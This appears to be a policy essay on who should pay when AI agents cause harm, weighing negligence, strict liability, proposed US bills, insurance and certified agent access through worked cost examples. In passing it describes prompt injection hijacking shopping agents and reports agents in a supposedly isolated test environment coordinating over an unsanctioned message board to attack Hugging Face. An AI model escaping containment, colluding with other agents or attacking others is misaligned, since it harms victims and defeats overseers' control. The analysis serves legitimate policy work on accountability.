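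| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining chance | Expected loss | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 2.0% | $20 | $20 |
| Provider | $2 | 1.2% | $12 | $14 |
| Provider and platform | $6 | 0.6% | $6 | $12 |
| All three | $31 | 0.1% | $1 | $32 |

The best result is $12, with the filter and the order check but no user review, because the review costs $25 and prevents only $5 of losses.

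If users bear the whole loss, as current contracts are largely meant to ensure, nobody takes care. Users won't spend $25 to save $5, and the provider and platform save nothing by acting. The total stays at $20. Users would pay up to $8 more for an agent with a filter, so competition could solve part of the problem, but only if users could tell which agents had one.

The provider is the least-cost avoider, because it prevents $8 of losses for $2. If it has to pay for every loss, it installs the filter and the total falls to $14. It would also gain by paying the platform $4 to check orders, which would save it $6. But a provider usually has no contract with the marketplaces its agent visits, so this deal may never happen.

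Splitting the loss equally between provider and platform, regardless of who was careless, doesn't help. The filter saves the provider $4, half of $8, so the provider still spends $2 on it. The order check saves the platform only $3, half of $6, and costs $4, so the platform doesn't do it. The total is again $14.

An unequal split could work here, such as 30% of the loss to the provider and 70% to the platform, because the provider acts if it bears at least a quarter and the platform acts if it bears at least two-thirds. But a judge would need to know both companies' costs to choose that split. If the order check cost $5, the platform would need to bear five-sixths of the loss, and the two required shares would add up to more than the whole loss. The check would still be worthwhile, because it saves $6, but no split would produce both precautions, which is Holmström's problem.

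His solution was to let the payments add up to more than the loss. If the provider and the platform each paid $1,000, and half of the total went to the state as a fine, the order check would save the platform the full $6.

A negligence rule gets the same result without a fine. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. A court that applied this test would require the filter and the order check, which cost less than the harm they prevent, but not the user's review. A company that skipped its precaution would pay for the losses the precaution would have prevented. The provider would face $8 in damages if it skipped the $2 filter, and the platform would face $6 if it skipped the $4 order check, so both would act and the total would be $12.

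| Rule | Provider's filter | Platform's order check | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear the loss | No | No | $20 |
| Provider pays for every loss | Yes | No | $14 |
| Provider and platform each pay half | Yes | No | $14 |
| Each pays the full loss, half as a fine | Yes | Yes | $12 |
| Negligence, judged against the $12 result | Yes | Yes | $12 |

Negligence still leaves an expected loss of $6 per user that neither company pays for. A user who knows about this risk can weigh it when deciding whether to use an agent. But suppose the losses fall on strangers, such as shopkeepers whose websites agents overload, and an agent is worth $10 a year to its user. The precautions cost $6 and the strangers lose another $6, so the total cost is more than the agent is worth. The user would still keep the agent under negligence, because the user pays only for the precautions, but would give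 it up under strict liability, because the price would have to cover at least $12. The economic case for strict liability is therefore stronger when agents harm strangers than when they harm their own users.

### When the assumptions fail

Few people sue over $1,000. If only one victim in five makes a claim, the provider's expected damages for skipping the filter fall from $8 to $1.60, less than the filter costs, and the platform's fall to $1.20. Both then stop taking care and the total returns to $20, even though the courts apply the right standard in every case they hear. Class actions, card disputes and regulators' lawsuits can restore some of the incentive to take care, while liability caps and compulsory arbitration weaken it.

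Courts also make mistakes about who was careless. Suppose a judge decides that users who approve a bad order without reading it are careless, in one of the few US states where careless users recover nothing. Users still won't spend $25 on reviews, and the provider and platform now owe nothing, so they drop their precautions and the total is $20 again. Most states would instead reduce the user's damages. If a court cut them by half, the provider would still install its filter, but the platform would stop checking orders because checking would save it only $3. Judges should therefore be slow to blame users for clicking "approve", given how poorly people supervise agents in experiments. They have more reason to blame a user who didn't set a $300 spending limit, because setting one takes a minute.

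Judges have less to decide under strict liability. They still have to decide what caused the harm and how much it cost, but they don't have to work out what a filter should cost or how well it should work. This is an advantage when the technology changes every few months.

A company may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up has 10,000 customers and $1 million in assets. Each year there is a 2% chance that a single fraudulent page fools every customer's agent, causing $10 million in total losses. The filter would cost $20,000 a year and prevent $80,000 in expected losses. But the start-up can lose only its $1 million, so the filter reduces its own expected losses by only $8,000. It therefore has a financial reason to skip the filter under either negligence or strict liability.

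Contracts can undo any of these rules. If the law makes the provider pay but the provider's terms make users reimburse it, users bear the loss. This is less worrying between two large companies that understand the risk and can adjust the price than it is for a consumer, who can't negotiate and probably hasn't read the clause.

### What the proposals would change

The table compares the main proposals with the gaps that appeared in earlier failures. None of them closes every gap.

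| Proposal | Who would pay | Gap it narrows | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers, even careful ones | Circular responsibility | Platforms have little new reason to check orders |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers, for hacking | Hacking that no human intended | Bad purchases and other harm without hacking |
| Employer-style rule | Deployers | Circular responsibility | Missing operators |
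| Joint liability with contribution | Any liable company, for the full loss at first | Defendants who cannot pay | Platforms outside the agent's supply chain |
| Duty that begins on notice | Platforms that ignore a credible report | Sight without power | Harm before the report |
| Certified Delegation | Nobody, by itself | Missing operators | Compensation for victims |

### Making developers pay without proof of carelessness

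Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Discussion drafts are released for comment, and Trahan would still have to introduce a bill before Congress could pass it.

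This rule would help someone harmed by an agent despite the best available safeguards, the case that led Hawthorne to question negligence. The victim wouldn't have to find out which filter the developer used or prove that a better one existed. The developer couldn't avoid liability by pointing out that its customer had agreed to supervise the agent.

In the worked example, though, strict liability for the developer alone leads to the filter but no order check, for a total of $14. That is much better than $20, but it makes no use of the marketplace's knowledge of its sellers. A court could preserve both precautions by letting a developer that has paid a victim recover part of the money from a careless platform. The definition of harm also matters, because a strict rule limited to injuries and damaged property would not help the printer buyer.

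The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes a narrower version. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states that treats frontier AI as an "ultra-hazardous activity" and makes its developers strictly liable for catastrophes. According to the institute's summary, the bill also provides for class actions, bars forced arbitration and liability waivers, and voids contracts that make others indemnify a frontier developer. Those provisions address low rates of claiming and contracts that shift losses. But the bill covers only catastrophes, so it would not apply to a $1,000 printer order.

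Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, an unlikely supporter of strict liability, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". But as Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, he and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue for relying on existing law. Existing law often requires proof of carelessness and gives third parties little protection against financial loss, so it doesn't hold creators liable in the way Bessent describes. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law must change before AI companies will be held responsible for what their systems do.

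### Liability for agents that hack

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The day before, Hawley had chaired a hearing on "rogue" agents and called for new regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" the bill, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they had introduced it. The bill is not law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

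The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the fullest account of its terms. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

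For developers, this is close to a negligence rule with criminal penalties added. It would narrow the gap in liability for hacking that no human intended. The leading model providers test their models' hacking skills and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about those skills. The argument in court would be over which safeguards were reasonable.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be a good test of a negligence rule. More than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to an investigation described by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI had put the agents in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. A jury would have to decide whether that was a reasonable safeguard or whether OpenAI should also have had someone watching the agents closely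 enough to notice the message board. Under strict liability, Hugging Face wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable.

The rule for operators is weaker because it depends on what they know. An operator who never reads the logs may escape liability more easily than one who reads them and reacts too slowly. This gives operators a reason not to monitor their agents, which is a concern because the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh hardly supervised it. Extending the "should have known" standard to operators would remove that incentive.

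The bill would also do little about harm that agents cause without hacking anything, such as the printer order, which went through the buyer's own account, or a defamatory blog post.

### Treating deployers like employers

Another approach is to extend vicarious liability to software, so that a business pays for its AI agent's wrongs as it would for an employee's. The victim would know whom to sue, and the business couldn't reduce its liability by replacing staff with software.

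The rule could also influence the companies that supply the agent. A hotel chain that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to set tight limits on it and pay more for one with a good filter. Unlike a consumer buying a printer, the hotel chain may be able to demand test results or a promise of compensation from the developer. But if the developer's standard terms exclude such promises, the rule puts no pressure on the developer.

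The comparison with employees is imperfect because, as Reed and colleagues point out, an agent may confuse correlation with cause, may tolerate more or less risk than its user would, and can't reliably explain its decisions. A manager who has supervised people for years may therefore misjudge what an agent will do. Reed and colleagues write about regulation rather than compensation. They would keep the business using the agent primarily responsible, but would also consider how much each supplier contributed to the risk, knew about it and could have prevented it.

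The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 federal bill, would put more of the liability on developers. A deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers could still be liable for misusing the system or modifying it without authorisation. The dismissal rule would protect a small hotel from paying for a fault in a large company's model, but it could also remove much of the hotel's reason to supervise the agent, unless "misuse" includes poor supervision.

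Pearson (2026) goes further and proposes shielding AI's end users from negligence claims because the models are complex and unpredictable. In the worked example a shield costs nothing, since user review isn't worth $25. But users make some choices that nobody else can, such as how much an agent may spend and whether to leave it running after it has attacked someone. A shield should cover a user who fails to notice a hidden instruction, but not one who ignores an obvious warning.

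### Joint liability, with the companies settling up later

When companies are jointly and severally liable, a company that pays the victim in full can claim *contribution*, a fair share of the payment, from the others. The victim doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. The companies have the logs and can argue about that among themselves.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) uses this approach in a second model bill, on product liability. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable, with each one's share based on its "actual contribution to the harm". A draft federal bill from March 2026, described by Mondaq, would make developers and deployers jointly liable where both contributed. Under that bill, developers could also have to pay for financial harm, which would help the printer buyer.

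How courts calculate contribution determines whether both companies take care. If courts divide the loss according to how much each company could have prevented, the provider in the worked example pays four-sevenths and the platform three-sevenths. Checking orders then saves the platform about $2.57 but costs $4, so the platform doesn't check them. If the company that skipped a worthwhile precaution has to reimburse the other for the resulting losses, checking saves the platform the full $6, so it checks the orders. Courts should therefore base contribution on fault, even when the victim doesn't have to prove fault.

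Joint liability also changes which companies work together. A large provider that might have to pay for the mistakes of a start-up that becomes insolvent has a reason to inspect the start-up's agent, demand insurance or refuse to sell to it. Inspection would be useful, but refusal would hurt small companies with good products.

Neither bill's list of liable companies clearly includes a marketplace that someone else's agent visits. If the marketplace isn't included, a victim could recover the whole loss from the agent's developer, but the developer might have no claim against a marketplace that ignored a suspicious seller.

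### A platform duty that begins on notice

A platform could instead become liable once it receives a credible report and fails to act. US copyright law has worked roughly like this since 1998. Websites can lose their protection from copyright claims if they leave infringing material up after a proper notice. The duty takes little work because a platform only needs to check the listing or account in the report, not every order.

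Suppose a fraudulent listing fools 40 agents a day for ten days, and an agent's developer reports it at the end of the second day. A marketplace that removes the listing at once prevents 320 bad orders worth $320,000. If it leaves the listing up, it pays for those 320 orders but not for the 80 placed before the report.

The rule works badly against fast fraud. Buyers usually don't complain about missing printers until the delivery date has passed, and by then the seller may be gone. A developer that checks its agents' baskets could report the listing much sooner, if the marketplace has a channel for such reports.

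A duty based only on actual notice would reward platforms that make reporting difficult. The law should also count a report as received if a reasonable complaints system would have picked it up. Someone who knowingly files a false report should pay for any sales lost as a result.

### Who decides whether the agent gets in?

Liability affects how careful a platform is with the agents it admits, but a platform can avoid this liability by admitting none. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether agents are admitted. They define a delegation right as a user's authority to let an automated agent use privileges the user already has on an account. The user can revoke this authority at any time, and the agent acts as the user's representative and may not do anything the user isn't allowed to do. The right does not include scraping a website or getting around its security.

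Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements in a mathematical model of a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each party first makes investments that are useful mainly in this relationship. For example, the provider might adapt its agent to one marketplace. The parties then bargain over the gains, and each receives its *Shapley value*, the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join.

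Under *Platform Control*, the platform can exclude any agent. This discourages investment, a problem economists call *hold-up*. Suppose the three parties can create $6 million together but nothing if any one of them is missing, and each gets $2 million. An agent provider that must first spend $2.5 million adapting its product would lose money, so it doesn't invest.

Under *User Control*, the user has a protected right to bring an agent. If the user and provider can then create $4 million without the platform's cooperation, the Shapley value gives each of them about $2.67 million and the platform about $0.67 million. The provider now makes the investment, but it spends too little on safety because it doesn't pay for all the harm its agent causes to the platform and to strangers.

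Zhang and Xu prefer a third arrangement, *Certified Delegation*. An agent gets protected access if it meets verifiable requirements on matters such as authorisation, revocation, audit records, request rates and data use. The platform can't reject a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it can exclude one that fails the requirements. Their simulations suggest that this arrangement wastes less than either extreme, though they chose the model's values for illustration rather than estimating them from a real dispute. They expect platform control to work better where privacy or harm to third parties matters most.

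A certificate could require an agent to have the filter from the worked example before it makes its first purchase. This requirement would work even if victims don't file claims or a start-up has too little money to be deterred by a lawsuit. The certificate would also give agents a reason to identify themselves, since an agent that did so could no longer be excluded just for being an agent.

But a certified agent can still order four printers, and the certificate alone doesn't determine who pays for them. A platform that has to admit the agent can fairly object to paying for everything the agent does. A reasonable arrangement would make the agent's developer responsible for meeting the certificate's requirements and the platform responsible for its own sellers and order checks. Somebody also has to run the certification, and if Amazon did, the arrangement would amount to Platform Control.

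Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. According to his office (2026), the bill would let agents "openly and securely access a range of online platforms" and require them to be loyal to their users. Like Certified Delegation, it would weaken a platform's power to exclude its rivals' agents.

### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer when the people who cause harm can't pay for it, as with car accidents. It can also make companies more careful if the insurer checks what they do. For the start-up with 10,000 customers, full cover would cost at least $200,000 a year without the filter and $120,000 with it, so the start-up would spend $20,000 on the filter to save $80,000 in premiums. If the insurer can't tell whether the filter works, it charges companies the same with or without it, and the insurance no longer gives them a reason to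 buy it.

A *bond* is money that a company sets aside in advance to pay any victims. It doesn't have to cover the whole loss to make the company careful. Installing the filter saves the start-up 0.8% of whatever it stands to lose, so spending the $20,000 becomes worthwhile once the start-up has $2.5 million at stake. A bond of $1.5 million on top of its $1 million in assets would be enough. Victims of the full $10 million loss would still recover only a quarter of it.

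Insurers have been cautious about AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general business policies. A business whose policy includes such a clause may wrongly believe that its agent is covered. Specialist cover is available from companies such as the start-up AIUC, which combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. This gives its customers a reason to meet the standard.

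Insurers prefer risks that strike their customers separately, as house fires usually do. But a new prompt injection could work on every agent built on the same model in one afternoon, so an insurer covering 50 developers of such agents might face 50 claims at once. This makes cover more expensive and limits how much any insurer will sell. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill contains a finding that no individual victim, deployer or downstream provider can absorb or insure the largest losses.

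Compulsory insurance makes most sense for ordinary losses, where claims will be frequent enough for insurers to learn from. Lawmakers could start by requiring it for commercial agents that can spend money or sign contracts, and set the minimum cover according to how much those agents can spend. If they required unlimited cover for every agent, insurers might refuse to sell it, which would effectively ban the agents.

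### Rewarding companies that identify agents and keep records

Liability can put honest companies at a disadvantage. A developer is easier to sue when its agent carries its name than when the agent is anonymous, and a detailed log may be the best evidence against the company that kept it. Heavier liability could therefore lead some developers to keep fewer logs and leave their names off their agents.

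One option is to offer companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls ordinary liability the stick and immunity the carrot. In principle, companies with immunity would have less reason to hide their problems.

Full immunity could easily backfire. Suppose the provider and platform in the worked example could each escape liability by keeping records that cost $1 per user. Both would keep the records and drop their real precautions, which cost more. The total cost would be $22, which is worse than doing nothing, because the records wouldn't prevent any losses.

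A smaller reward for identifying agents and keeping reliable records would avoid this. A company that does both could face ordinary negligence, so a claimant would have to prove it was careless. If the company hid its agents or deleted its logs, the court would presume it was careless unless it proved otherwise. The EU's new product liability law similarly presumes that a product is defective when a company refuses to disclose evidence. Honest companies would have an advantage in court but would still be liable for harm they caused by skipping precautions.

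Immunity is easier to justify for someone who helps in an emergency. A developer that pauses purchases for 30 minutes after a credible warning shouldn't owe damages to a seller who turns out to be innocent, provided it acted in good faith and ended the pause on time. If it could be held liable, its lawyers may advise it not to pause purchases at all.

### Objections from developers

The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. This protection is fair when a fraudster uses a general model to write a convincing email. It is much less fair when a stranger's web page takes over a shopping agent, because developers already know about this kind of attack and users can't prevent it. A rule can hold a developer responsible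 for weak defences against known attacks without making it pay for every crime committed with its model.

A related objection is that lawsuits come too late. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the standard reply that companies that might have to pay damages have a reason to test for risks and build protections before release. This incentive depends on the company expecting to be caught and being able to pay. Where neither is true, a direct requirement such as a spending cap will do more to prevent harm than the threat of damages.

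Small developers have a stronger complaint. A filter may cost $20,000 a year whether it protects 10,000 users or 1,000. That is $2 per user for the larger developer but $20 for the smaller one, more than the $8 of losses it prevents per user. Under a negligence rule, a court would therefore not require the smaller developer to build its own filter. Strict liability would still make that developer pay for the losses, possibly driving it out of business.

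However, the smaller company's customers lose just as much when its agent fails. The cheapest solution is for the model provider to build one good filter and supply it to all the developers that use its model. The provider has a reason to do this if it is liable for attacks on its model and can't shift that liability to those developers. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void business-to-business contracts that shift liability in this way. Limiting strict liability to the largest developers would also protect start-ups, though it would leave some victims with only a negligence claim.

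Open-source developers have less control than anyone else in the chain. They can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded, and a volunteer who gives software away has no sales revenue to pay for insurance. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban models that anyone can download, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought such models were more likely to have the opposite effect.

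The Future of Life Institute's bill treats a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably alters it". People routinely strip the safety limits from downloadable models, so a court could well find that alteration foreseeable and hold the original developer liable. This gives a large company a useful reason to test a dangerous model before releasing it. But the same rule would mostly stop people from sharing software if it applied to a volunteer's shopping tool. A sensible compromise would exempt non-commercial publishers and hold the business that runs the software responsible.

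That leaves people harmed by an agent run at home by someone with no money. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers, and a small levy on commercial agents' purchases could fund similar compensation for victims of untraceable or penniless operators. The levy would pay for the harm but would not make those operators more careful.
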